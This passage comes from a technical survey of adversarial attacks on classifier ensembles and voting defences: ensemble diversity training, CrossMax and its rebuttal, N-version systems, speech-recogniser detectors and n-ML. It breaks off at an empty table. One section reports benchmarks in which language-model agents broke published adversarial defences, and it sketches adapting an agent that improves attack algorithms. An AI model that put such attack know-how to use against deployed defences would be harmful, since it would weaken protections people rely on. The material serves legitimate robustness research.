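Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. Devvrit and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 56.4% for the summed logits of three TRADES models under AutoAttack, and 54.9% for a majority vote of three TRADES models under the weakest-first version. For the mixed ensemble, in which one member's logits often decided the sum, the majority vote had the higher robust accuracy. The sums and the votes faced different attacks, but the difficulty of attacking a hard vote should have favoured the majority vote of TRADES models, which still had a lower robust accuracy than the sum.

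### Where the linear model fails

For real networks, the formula probably overstates how much extra perturbation a vote demands. The three TRADES models, whose perturbations had cosines of about 0.5, allow a rough check. The formula's factor of 1.15 would make an attack on their vote at ε = 8/255 about as hard as an attack on one model at 6.9/255. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from published defences, reports 85.4% accuracy for a TRADES model on unaltered images. If accuracy falls linearly with ε from there to the 54% that one of Devvrit's models scored at 8/255, voting should have added about four percentage points, but it added less than one.

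Part of the reason may be that the formula allows only one way to fool each member. A network with ten labels has curved boundaries between the correct label and nine wrong ones. An attacker can search for a wrong label and a direction to which two members are both vulnerable, even if their steepest directions differ. The ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues attacked in 2016 had almost perpendicular gradients, and for such networks the formula gives a perturbation twice as large for fooling all four as for fooling one. The joint perturbations were only about 1.3 times as large as those crafted on one network. Neither attack looked for the smallest perturbation, though, so the comparison is rough.

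The formula can also understate the perturbation needed, because it doesn't account for the valid range of pixel values and may require brightening a pixel that is already white. If the perturbation budget is too small, no such perturbation exists, and more computation won't help.

Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s, set an L2 budget of 2.3 and computed the perturbation that fools the most classifiers on each of 100 images. On 34 images, no permitted perturbation fooled all five. The classifiers gave 64 correct outputs in total, all on those 34 images. Since each of those images had at least one correct output, at most 15 can have had three or more. The attacker could therefore beat a majority vote on at least 85 of the 100 images, but could fool all five classifiers on only 66.

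### Gradients, subsets and queries

The usual unit of computation is one gradient, meaning one forward and backward pass of the image through one member. The table counts gradients for one CIFAR-10 image, using the 150 steps that Devvrit and colleagues gave PGD.

| Attack | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Weakest member first | 150, plus forward runs | 150, plus forward runs | 150, plus forward runs |
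| Sum over all members | 450 | 750 | 1,350 |
| Every smallest majority in turn | 900 | 4,500 | 94,500 |
| Every smallest majority and every wrong label | 8,100 | 40,500 | 850,500 |

At each step, the weakest-first attack runs every member forward to find the weakest, but it needs only one backward run. If forward and backward runs take equally long, the attack needs twice as much computation as a single-model attack when there are three members, and five times as much when there are nine. Summing a loss over all members needs three times as much for three members and nine times as much for nine.

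Computation grows steeply only for the exhaustive attacks, because the number of smallest majorities rises from 3 for three members to 10 for five and 126 for nine. Trying every wrong label multiplies the work by another nine. The extra work doesn't always make the attack stronger. Devvrit's attack on all three pairs left the mixed vote with higher accuracy than weakest-first AutoAttack did. Weakest-first AutoAttack also took substantial computation, with up to 20 runs per image, two aimed at any wrong label and two at each of the nine wrong labels.

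The extra computation is mostly a problem for the evaluator. At an assumed 1,000 gradients a second, the attack in the last row of the table takes 8 seconds per image against three members and 14 minutes against nine. Either is manageable for an attacker with one stop sign to alter. An evaluator who wants robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needs almost a day for three members and 98 days for nine, and is likely to use a weaker attack instead. Large ensembles may therefore look more robust partly because evaluators have attacked them less thoroughly.

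For linear members, the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the ensemble. Perdomo and Singer prove that if the members' gradients have length 1, PGD on a weighted average of reverse hinge losses gets within β of the lowest possible value in ε²/β² steps. With ε = 1.3 and β = 0.1, that is 169 steps for any number of members or pixels, although each step needs a gradient from every member. Their NP-completeness result suggests that finding the best group to fool can be much harder in large ensembles. Their full randomised attack on five ImageNet networks used 30 rounds of 40 steps. That took 6,000 gradients per image, compared with 200 for one round, and most of the extra computation doesn't help against a hard vote.

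An attacker without the weights has to query the system. Each query returns one output from the voter, so querying nine members takes the attacker no more effort than querying one, and the system's owner supplies the extra computation. How much each answer reveals matters more. If the system reports scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time, which takes 3,073 queries per step on a CIFAR-10 image and about 461,000 for 150 steps. If it reports only a label, the attacker can still move the image along some direction and find where the label changes. Halving the search interval ten times locates that point to within a thousandth of the starting range.

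Under unanimity, the attacker can also infer from an abstention that at least one member has changed its label, then keep that change and work on the others. The attacker would not see this progress if the system always output a label.

Devvrit and colleagues' three voting ensembles were 5 to 8 points more accurate under RayS, a label-only attack tested on about 2,500 images, than under the best white-box attack. Hiding the weights therefore made a larger difference in this test than voting did. The study doesn't include RayS results for single models, so the results don't show whether voting makes query attacks harder.

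### The labour of designing the attack

An attacker also has to devise an attack that suits the defence, which used to require an expert, but language models can now do part of this work. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can break published defences against adversarial images. Its agents together broke 37% of the defences in researchers' original code and 87% of a second set, taken from a self-study course, where the code is short and easy to read. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the first set and 79% of the second, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only 13% of the first but 75% of the second.

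The first version, from March 2025, contains 51 real defences and 24 exercises. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and may also receive the paper. Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, got through each:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and obtain class probabilities | 31 |
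| Make that computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

A hard vote makes the second step difficult, which is making the defence differentiable. When the agent could run a defence but failed at this step, the cause was almost always an operation with no obvious differentiable substitute. Counting labels is such an operation, but known surrogates solve the problem for votes, so an agent that recognises the vote could in principle apply one.

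The agents of March 2025 did not manage this. None of them broke EMPIR, one of the 51 defences, although human researchers had already broken its mixed-precision vote by summing the members' logits. The same researchers had also defeated a defence that combines several models using error-correcting codes, and no agent broke that one either. Giving the agent a published attack on a defence didn't noticeably improve its success rate. Old code was often the obstacle, and the agents failed on all 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence is strong.

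The attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, even a low success rate can be enough, because an attacker can try many times and check each result automatically by running the image through the members and counting the votes.

*AutoAdvExBench* counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. That test is too coarse for a vote among robust models, where a difference of two or three points decides whether the vote is better than its best member. An attack that cuts such a vote's accuracy from 85% to 57%, for example, doesn't count as a success. The agents' attacks were also weaker than AutoAttack on single robust models. At best, they cut accuracy to 57.2% on a TRADES model and 61.6% on a MART model, while Devvrit and colleagues cut the accuracy of their own TRADES and MART models to about 54% and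 55%.

These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. In 2026, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the more open-ended task of rewriting the optimisation algorithms used to attack language models. It started with the existing attacks, their results and a score to improve, and could run its own experiments on a computing cluster. No comparable test on voting image classifiers seems to exist, but adapting the procedure to them would require little more than a different score, such as the number of images the vote gets wrong.

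## Training members to resist a joint attack

Networks trained in the ordinary way share many weaknesses, even when they start from different random weights. *TREND* measured this on CIFAR-10 by crafting PGD images on one network at ε = 8/255 and testing them on a second network of the same design. For ResNet-18, about 90% of the images also fooled the second network, and the figure rose to 98% with another standard optimiser. For VGG-11, an older and simpler design, the figure was 59% with the first optimiser and 52% with the other.

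A designer can defend against a joint attack by training the members to have different weaknesses, or by training them on adversarial examples so that each has fewer weaknesses that the others might share.

### Losses that make members differ

Diversity training adds a term to the usual training loss that grows when the members are alike. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, apply it to the probabilities that members give to wrong labels. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting or ADP, deletes the correct label from member i's list of probabilities and scales the rest to a vector qᵢ of length 1. Training then minimises

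−Σ log pᵢ(y) − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(QᵀQ)

Here p̄ is the members' average prediction, and H is its entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Q is the matrix with columns qᵢ, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. For two members, the determinant equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. If A puts all its leftover probability on "speed limit 80" and B puts all of its on "yield", the determinant is 1. If both spread their leftover probability over the wrong labels in the same proportions, the determinant is 0 and the loss becomes infinite.

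If ADP works as intended, a perturbation that fools A and B pushes them to different wrong labels, so a strict majority vote abstains. The loss does not directly make either member harder to fool, so ADP offers little protection against an attacker who only wants the vote to abstain.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise similar gradients instead. If gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the image, their gradient alignment loss is

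log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

with the sum running over all pairs of members. The exponential gives the most closely aligned pair the most influence. For three members, the loss is 1.60 if every cosine is 0.5, 1.10 if the gradients are perpendicular, and 0.60 if they lie in a plane 120 degrees apart. This cosine is the ρ of the linear model, so the method targets the quantity that sets the extra perturbation in that model.

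Gradients at the original image say little about the directions that will work after several attack steps. TRS, which Yang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, therefore adds a second penalty for each pair:

λₐ · |cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)| + λ_b · max (‖gᵢ(x′)‖ + ‖gⱼ(x′)‖)

The maximum runs over all images x′ within a small distance of the original, and λₐ and λ_b are weights. The second term penalises steep gradients anywhere in that neighbourhood. An attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the label of a member with a shallower gradient, so this part of TRS makes each member more robust individually, regardless of the angles between the members' gradients.

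DVERGE (2020), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, trains each member on images that exploit the other members' weaknesses. Suppose the training set contains a stop sign and a yield sign:

1. Alter the stop sign, within a perturbation budget, until B's internal features for it resemble those B computes for the yield sign.
2. Train A and C to output "stop" for the altered image.
3. Do the same with images altered against A and against C.

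The loss for member i is Σ −log pᵢ(y | x′ⱼ), where x′ⱼ is the image altered against member j, y is the original image's label, and the sum is over every member j other than i. Member B never trains on the images altered against it, so it can stay vulnerable to them while members A and C learn to resist them.

### How the diversity losses fared

Kariyappa and Qureshi presented their method as a defence against transfer attacks, and DVERGE also reports that its main advantage over earlier ensembles is against these attacks. Both methods can help when the weights stay secret. Neither trains the members on a perturbation optimised against all of them together, which is what a white-box attacker would use.

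The re-tests with MORA, the joint attack that reweights members as it runs, covered ensembles trained to reduce transfer between members. Most had robust accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.02, about 5/255, and on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.01, whether the system combined labels, probabilities or logits. Both budgets are below the usual 8/255, and a larger budget can only lower robust accuracy further. Yu and colleagues said earlier attacks had missed so much because diversity training had made the gradients a poor guide, and because adding up gradients that point in different directions can cancel the attacker's progress.

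ADP had failed an earlier round of tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed a separate attack for each of 13 published defences. Three were ensembles: ADP, the mixed-precision vote EMPIR, and a system based on error-correcting codes. All 13 failed to protect their models, according to Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*.

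In an error-correcting design, each label corresponds to a string of bits, different members predict different bits, and the system outputs the label whose string is closest to the predictions. Philippon and Gagné (2023) report in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that an improved version of this design resists adaptive attacks better than an ordinary ensemble. Adversarial training adapted to the codes increased this resistance further.

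The linear model suggests why diversity alone does so little. In one 2017 test, an attacker could fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network with perturbations whose L2 length averaged 0.11. In the linear model, the best arrangement of three such members only doubles the perturbation needed to beat a majority vote, to 0.22. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, nearly eight times as long. Real networks are not linear, but no choice of angles in the model closes that gap, so the members' own decision boundaries have to move further from the inputs.

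### Adversarial training for the whole set

Adversarial training does move them. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared training each member on its own adversarial examples with training the whole set as if it were one model. Their system is a soft vote that averages probabilities. At each training step, the procedure for the whole set runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and run seven attack steps against the averaged prediction, with ε = 8/255.
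2. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction on the original images and on the altered ones.
3. Update the weights of every member to lower the sum of the two losses.

The members start from different random weights, and the loss has no diversity term. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The researchers created the transferred images using two ordinary networks outside the ensemble.

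| Model | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95 | 9 | 4 | 26 |
| Two ordinary networks | 95 | 38 | 2 | 22 |
| One adversarially trained network | 84 | 45 | 44 | 81 |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85 | 47 | 47 | 84 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | n/a | n/a | 47 | n/a |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 87 | 52 | 52 | 85 |

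The pair of ordinary networks shows that an ensemble can easily look more robust than it is. After 20 steps of PGD, the pair classified 38% of images correctly, not far below the adversarially trained network, and four ordinary networks reached 43%. But the pair's accuracy fell to 22% on transferred adversarial images, a sign of gradient masking, and to 2% after 500 steps of PGD.

Averaging two separately trained robust networks scored three points higher than using one. A wider single network with roughly as many parameters as the pair gained the same three points. Joint training added another five. Devvrit and colleagues also found that separate training brought a small gain: voting among separately trained robust models scored 2.2 points higher than the best member.

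In the paper, four jointly trained members together scored 49.7% under the strongest attack tried, while the best member attacked alone scored 43.9%. This gap is weaker evidence for redundancy than it appears, because joint training never required any member to work alone. Attacked separately, the other members scored 38.7%, 34.4% and 23.7%, and the weakest correctly classified only 49% of unaltered images. A fairer baseline is the single adversarially trained network in the table, which scored 44% using a quarter of the computation. The gain over that baseline is also roughly six points.

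The advantage of joint training over separate training could also be smaller than five points. The researchers attacked both pairs through their averaged probabilities. For the four-member set, they also tried averaging the members' own losses, and the strongest attack lowered its score from 52% to 49.7%. The same attack might also lower the jointly trained pair's score.

Joint training also ties the members to their voting rule. The four members classified 64%, 79%, 69% and 49% of unaltered images correctly, which averages 2.6 correct votes per image, fewer than the three needed for a strict majority. The soft vote still reached 87.6% on unaltered images, probably because members were more confident when they were right. Replacing it with a hard vote would require testing the system again. Members from different suppliers would also be difficult to train together.

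### Combining many weak defences

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by about ten points for the networks above. Some designers have therefore hoped to combine defences that are each weak but fail in different ways. In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues tested three such combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, using attacks designed for them. They started from images the classifier had read correctly and looked for the smallest perturbation that would get past each combination. The table gives the average L2 lengths of these perturbations.

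| Combined defence | Dataset | Without the combination | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist with 20 specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | n/a | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | n/a | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of the image: the original, a copy with fewer brightness levels and a smoothed copy. The system flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. An attacker followed gradients through the original and smoothed versions, and used the copy with fewer brightness levels only to check whether the attack had succeeded.

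In the CIFAR-10 row, fooling the classifier after the reduction in brightness levels took a larger perturbation (0.945) than fooling the whole system. It can't really require a larger one, because nearly every image that gets past the whole system must also fool that part. The figure probably reflects a poor search, since rounding removes the gradient. If He and colleagues had tested only that part, they would have overestimated its strength by more than half.

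The second system works almost like a unanimous vote. Its generalist chooses among all ten digits, and each specialist chooses among a subset. The subsets come in complementary pairs, so exactly ten specialists can output any given digit. To get a confident wrong output, the attacker has to make those ten and the generalist choose the same wrong label. This took a perturbation only 6% longer than fooling a generalist alone. In the linear model, a 6% increase for 11 members corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 between their gradients, so training on different subsets of digits seems to have left the members nearly identical for the attacker's purposes.

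The three detectors came from unrelated papers, and the system rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. Getting past all three required about 60% more perturbation than fooling the unprotected network. This is the table's largest relative increase from combining members, but a perturbation of length 0.18 still changes each value by less than one brightness step on average. One detector added almost no protection, because 92% to 96% of the images crafted against either of the other two also got past it. Each adversarial image in the study took at most three minutes to compute.

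*ATHENA* argued in 2020 that diverse weak defences can be strong if there are enough of them. Each member transforms the image, for instance by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, then classifies the result with a network trained on images transformed the same way. The study built 72 such members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Error rates generally fell as it added members, and sets that mixed several kinds of transformation usually did better than sets with only rotations or only shifts. With four or more members, the sets matched or beat an adversarially trained model.

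Those comparisons used images crafted on an undefended network by an attacker who didn't know about the defence. The study also tested a majority vote against an attacker with full knowledge who used FGSM, the one-step attack. The vote's error rate was 10% to 20% lower than the undefended network's, except at the smallest perturbations, where the two did equally badly. Crafting an image took about five times as long. *ATHENA* also describes the difficulty of differentiating many transformations, even for an attacker who knows them, as an advantage, although a missing gradient only shows that the standard attack won't work.

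Liao and colleagues tested the same kind of system more severely on MNIST. They divided the 72 transformations into 14 that an attacker can undo, such as flips, shifts and quarter turns, and 58 that lose information. For a vote among the first 14, they used this joint attack:

1. Craft a perturbation against each member that is still right.
2. Undo that member's transformation, so that the perturbation applies to the original image.
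3. Average the perturbations and add the result to the image.
4. Drop the members that are now wrong, and repeat until every member is wrong or the perturbation exceeds 30% of the image's own L2 length.

The attack that averaged the members' changes cut the majority vote's accuracy from 99.70% to 15.32%. A version that instead kept the largest of the members' changes at each pixel left accuracy at 90.40%, so an evaluator who tried only that version would have judged the defence strong.

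Attacks crafted on a single network also fooled the majority vote. PGD images crafted on the member that shifts the digit up and to the left reduced the vote's accuracy to 16.74%, and images crafted on an ordinary network outside the set reduced it to 33.24%. These attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.3, and their perturbations had an L2 norm about 60% of the image's. The joint attack matched the best of them with perturbations half that size.

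Votes among members with irreversible transformations kept an accuracy of around 50% on the images from the outside network, and going from 14 members to 56 made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that any robustness these systems have comes from the irreversible transformations and not from the number of members. The claim about the number of members is well supported, but the claim about the transformations is weaker because they had no joint attack for these members and tested them only by transfer. An attacker could replace each irreversible step with a differentiable approximation, so accuracy against a joint attack may be well below 50%.

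### CrossMax and its rebuttal

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed the voter as well as the members. Their rule, CrossMax, is meant to stop one member with very large logits from deciding a soft vote. It works on the table of logits in three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's largest logit, so that its preferred label scores 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
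3. Give each label the median of its scores across members, and output the label with the highest median.

The example below takes the logits with which member A alone overturned a sum and adds a third label. The three numbers in each cell are for "stop", "speed limit 80" and "yield".

| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 20, 0 | −18, 0, −20 | −18, 0, −12 |
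| B | 8, 2, 0 | 0, −6, −8 | 0, −6, 0 |
| C | 9, 1, 0 | 0, −8, −9 | 0, −8, −1 |
| Median | | | 0, −6, −1 |

Adding the logits makes "speed limit 80" win by 23 to 19, but CrossMax outputs "stop". With an odd number of members, CrossMax outputs the label that a strict majority prefers, except in exact ties, because that label's median score is 0 and no score can be higher. An attacker who makes two of three members agree on a wrong label therefore beats CrossMax, just as they would beat a majority vote.

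CrossMax makes that attack harder to find. Suppose A, B and C all read "stop", and after step 1 they score "speed limit 80" at −3, −6 and −8. Step 2 turns these into 0, −3 and −5, so the median is B's score minus A's. An attacker can raise this median by pushing B towards "speed limit 80", or by pushing A, the member closest to being fooled, away from it. The score for "stop" stays at 0 and has no gradient. This rule would give standard PGD bad directions even if every member were easy to fool.

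Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested CrossMax on ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions, 4% with neither, and 0% with both in reverse order. They took a similar comparison on their full system as evidence that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients.

The full system applies CrossMax inside one network. It stacks copies of the image at four resolutions, adds random noise and shifts, and attaches a small classifier to each intermediate layer, so that the layers act as members. Here, step 3 takes the third-highest score instead of the median. The layers were treated as members because an attack on the last layers left the early and middle ones mostly right. That result tests whether an attack transfers between layers, so it is limited evidence about a joint attack on all of them.

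Without adversarial training, an ensemble of three of these networks scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With light adversarial training, it scored 78.13% and 51.28%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best published models at the time. The ensemble's CIFAR-10 scores come from 128 images, so they have a standard error of about four points.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, a rebuttal from November 2024, reported near-zero robustness, but its attack exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is easily visible.

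The group behind the rebuttal acknowledged the mistake and joined a second group that had been testing the defence independently. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the corrected results. The researchers trained single networks with the published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at ε = 8/255. Each PGD row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

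| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD crafted with a plain mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two tuned attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

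Replacing CrossMax with a mean when crafting the attack images lowered accuracy under PGD by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10, more than any other refinement, and by 12.4 points on CIFAR-100. The images still had to fool the real system, but ignoring its voting rule gave the attacker better search directions. Averaging over random draws also helped, because the noise made the loss vary between runs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a similar effect in a system that picks at random among diverse models, which could defeat ordinary PGD. AutoAttack still worked well against that system but missed most of the adversarial examples against CrossMax, so its success against one randomised ensemble does not guarantee success against another.

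A simple check would have exposed the problem in advance. Zhang and colleagues modified the defended network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation, which found one only 60% of the time. To avoid repeating their own earlier mistake, they now save the finished images and measure them with a separate program.

Fort replied with a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 against attacks that stay within the budget. That is higher than the 13.6% in the rebuttal but less than half the roughly 46% that a single network of this kind scored under AutoAttack. Fort also argues that some of the remaining failures shouldn't count, because the altered images look different to people too. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered image of a house as a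 road when choosing from a short list. The demonstration used two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations looked like anything recognisable.

The gains that have held up are a few percentage points, and they come from ensembles whose members trained on adversarial examples. Ensembles of ordinary networks appeared to gain far more, but most of that gain disappeared when attackers took more steps, averaged over the noise or replaced the voting rule with a smoother one. Zhang and colleagues could not test the CrossMax ensemble that scored 78.13%, because its adversarially trained models are not public. Its score is probably too high for the same reasons as the ordinary ensembles' scores, but its members may well keep some robustness that does not depend on the voting rule. One member scored 46.88% under AutoAttack without CrossMax or any vote among its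 layers, although the random noise in its input could have inflated that figure too.

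## What N-version machine learning studies measured

Research on N-version machine learning grew out of software reliability, where the main concern is an input that happens to cause a failure. Studies usually count how often the members fail together on ordinary images. Some also test adversarial inputs, but the model used to craft them varies between studies, and a robustness figure for a vote means little without knowing which model was used.

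### Error coverage without an attacker

Machida's 2019 proposal describes the diversity of a two-version system with two numbers. The first, α, is the share of the better member's misread images that the other member also misreads. The second, β, is the chance that a member that misreads one picture of a scene also misreads a second, for example from another camera. Suppose each member misreads 20% of images, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. Two members reading the same picture then both fail in 10% of scenes. One member reading two pictures misreads both in 8% of scenes, and two members reading a different picture each both fail in about 6%.

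The model counts a scene as a success if either reading is right, although a voter that receives two different labels can't determine which is correct. It also describes scenes drawn at random, so a small α doesn't stop an attacker who can find one image in the overlap within the perturbation budget. A sticker on a sign appears in both cameras' pictures, which can push β towards 1.

Later in 2019, Machida measured the overlap on MNIST digits and 62 kinds of Belgian traffic signs in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*. One set of members combined a small convolutional network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin. Another set combined three neural networks of different designs. Machida reports the coverage of errors, which is the share of test images that at least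 one member reads correctly, and the certainty, which is the share that all of them read correctly.

On MNIST, the convolutional network alone was right on 98.91% of digits. Adding the other two algorithms raised coverage to 99.34%, but a voter could reach that accuracy only by picking a correct answer whenever at least one member gave one. Machida estimated that a majority vote would be right on 98.07%, less than the convolutional network alone. The table gives the number of images misread. The first figure in the last column follows directly from Machida's estimate, and the other three come from the published coverage and certainty.

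| Members and dataset | Test images | Best member wrong | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms, MNIST | 10,000 | 109 | 66 | 193 |
| Three neural networks, MNIST | 10,000 | 89 | 29 | 90 |
| Three algorithms, Belgian signs | 2,520 | 130 | 86 | 230 |
| Three neural networks, Belgian signs | 2,520 | 130 | 64 | 149 |

The majority vote does not beat its best member in any of the four cases. In the first row, the random forest and the support vector machine corrected the convolutional network on 20 digits and outvoted it on 104 that it had read correctly. Formulas that assume independent failures would have predicted 99.85% accuracy for this vote. Machida turns these counts into a rule for designers: a three-member majority vote beats its best member only if that member is wrong alone more often than the other two are wrong together while it is right.

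Neither of Machida's studies includes an attacker. The closest test applies the same small change to every image, such as a two-pixel shift, a 20-degree rotation or random noise. Rotation alone made the convolutional network misclassify 31 of 45 stop signs, up from 3. Machida proposes using such changes to get diversity from a single network by having it classify several altered copies of an image. This raised coverage to 99.57% on MNIST but added none for stop signs, where the network classified all four copies correctly for only 29% of the signs.

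In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) applied N-version programming to deep networks. According to Machida, they varied the training process, the architecture and the training data. Gao and colleagues add that this improved fault tolerance, and neither account mentions an attacker. In *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) point out that further versions of a trained model take extra computation but no extra programming, so a system could run hundreds of them. They used a mathematical model to estimate the gain in reliability. That gain may not carry over to attacks, because in the linear model the extra perturbation an attacker needs soon stops growing as versions are added if the members' gradients are positively correlated.

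Sharif and colleagues object to N-version ensembles whose members all had standard training. Adversarial examples transfer between such members regardless of their algorithms or training data, so the researchers consider these ensembles often vulnerable, even to attackers who don't have the models' weights.

### Speech recognisers that check one another

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, built a detector for speech. An adversarial recording sounds like one sentence to a person, but a speech recogniser transcribes it as another, such as a command to a smart speaker. The system runs the recogniser that the speaker acts on, called the target, alongside several auxiliary ones:

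1. Every recogniser transcribes the recording.
2. The system converts each transcription into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds count as similar.
3. It compares the target's code with each auxiliary's and gives each pair a score from 0 (very different) to 1, using a standard measure of text similarity called Jaro-Winkler.
4. A trained classifier looks at the scores and decides whether the recording is adversarial.

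The detector was right 99.88% of the time, but the attacks available at the time each targeted a single recogniser. One used the weights of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. Another needed no weights, but could insert at most two words and changed the recording more. Neither was designed to make an auxiliary recogniser agree with the target, so the 99.88% applies to attackers who don't know about the other recognisers or ignore them.

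Zeng and colleagues did try to produce recordings that fool two recognisers, in three ways:

- They took recordings that already fooled Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, and used them as the starting point for an attack on DeepSpeech with the same command. The results fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi.
- They ran two attacks one after the other against two successive versions of DeepSpeech. No recording fooled both versions.
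- They changed one setting in Kaldi, and recordings made for the original no longer fooled the altered version.

The first two try to attack several members, but they optimise against one recogniser at a time, so the second optimisation can undo the first. Devvrit's weakest-first attack on image classifiers has the same problem and handles it by returning to members that have recovered. A joint attack could also have lowered both recognisers' losses in the same step. The failures show that recordings didn't transfer easily between these recognisers in 2019, but they don't rule out a recording that fools two at once.

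Zeng and colleagues simulated better attacks to prepare for them. The classifier takes only similarity scores as input, so they could train it on invented scores without making any audio. For example, with three auxiliaries, the scores 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40 would represent a recording that fools the target and two auxiliaries but not the third. Training the classifier to reject such cases moves it towards requiring all the recognisers to agree, and they expected it to keep detecting attacks as long as at least one recogniser isn't fooled. They left out recordings that fool every recogniser because they thought these would be difficult or impossible to make in the foreseeable future.

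This is a sensible way to train a detector, but it doesn't measure how hard the attack is. The invented scores assume that the attacker fails against at least one recogniser, and that assumption would have to be tested with a joint attack. The approach also makes denial of service easy, because an attacker can get a harmless recording rejected by disturbing one auxiliary.

Zeng and colleagues also argue that comparing final transcriptions is safer than comparing probabilities, which an attacker can adjust until they match. If the auxiliary systems still transcribe the original sentence, the attack can succeed only when that sentence closely resembles the attacker's command. This severely limits the commands an attacker can use, but an attacker might still change "turn the heating on" to "turn the heating off" because the two sentences are so similar.

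### n-ML: training members to disagree about attacks

Sharif and colleagues' n-ML trains each member to misclassify adversarial images according to its own derangement, a reordering of the labels that leaves none in its original place. The aim is that a perturbation targeting one wrong label splits the votes among different labels. If member A's derangement maps "speed limit 80" to "yield" and B's maps it to "no entry", an image that makes ordinary networks output "speed limit 80" should make A output "yield" and B output "no entry".

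Training uses the ordinary images and a second set of adversarial images crafted on ordinary networks. If x̃ is an image crafted to produce the wrong label t, and d is the member's derangement, training minimises

average of −log p(y | x) + λ · average of −log p(d[t] | x̃)

The first average is over ordinary images x with correct labels y, and the second is over adversarial images. Sharif and colleagues set λ to 2. They crafted an adversarial image for every wrong label at each of four perturbation budgets up to 8/255, giving 36 per CIFAR-10 training image and 168 per GTSRB training image. These images need to be generated only once, and each member then takes about as long to train as an ordinary network.

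Ten labels have 1,334,961 derangements, but at most nine members can each send every label to a different place from the others. With 43 kinds of road sign, the limit is 42. Two labels have only one derangement, so the method can't protect a system that only decides whether a pedestrian is present.

The next table shows how single networks classified adversarial images, in percent. The images were made using ordinary networks, and those used to test the n-ML members were made using networks that were not used in the members' training. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

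| Dataset | Ordinary networks: unaltered images correct | Ordinary networks: attacker's label | n-ML members: unaltered images correct | n-ML members: attacker's label | n-ML members: prescribed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
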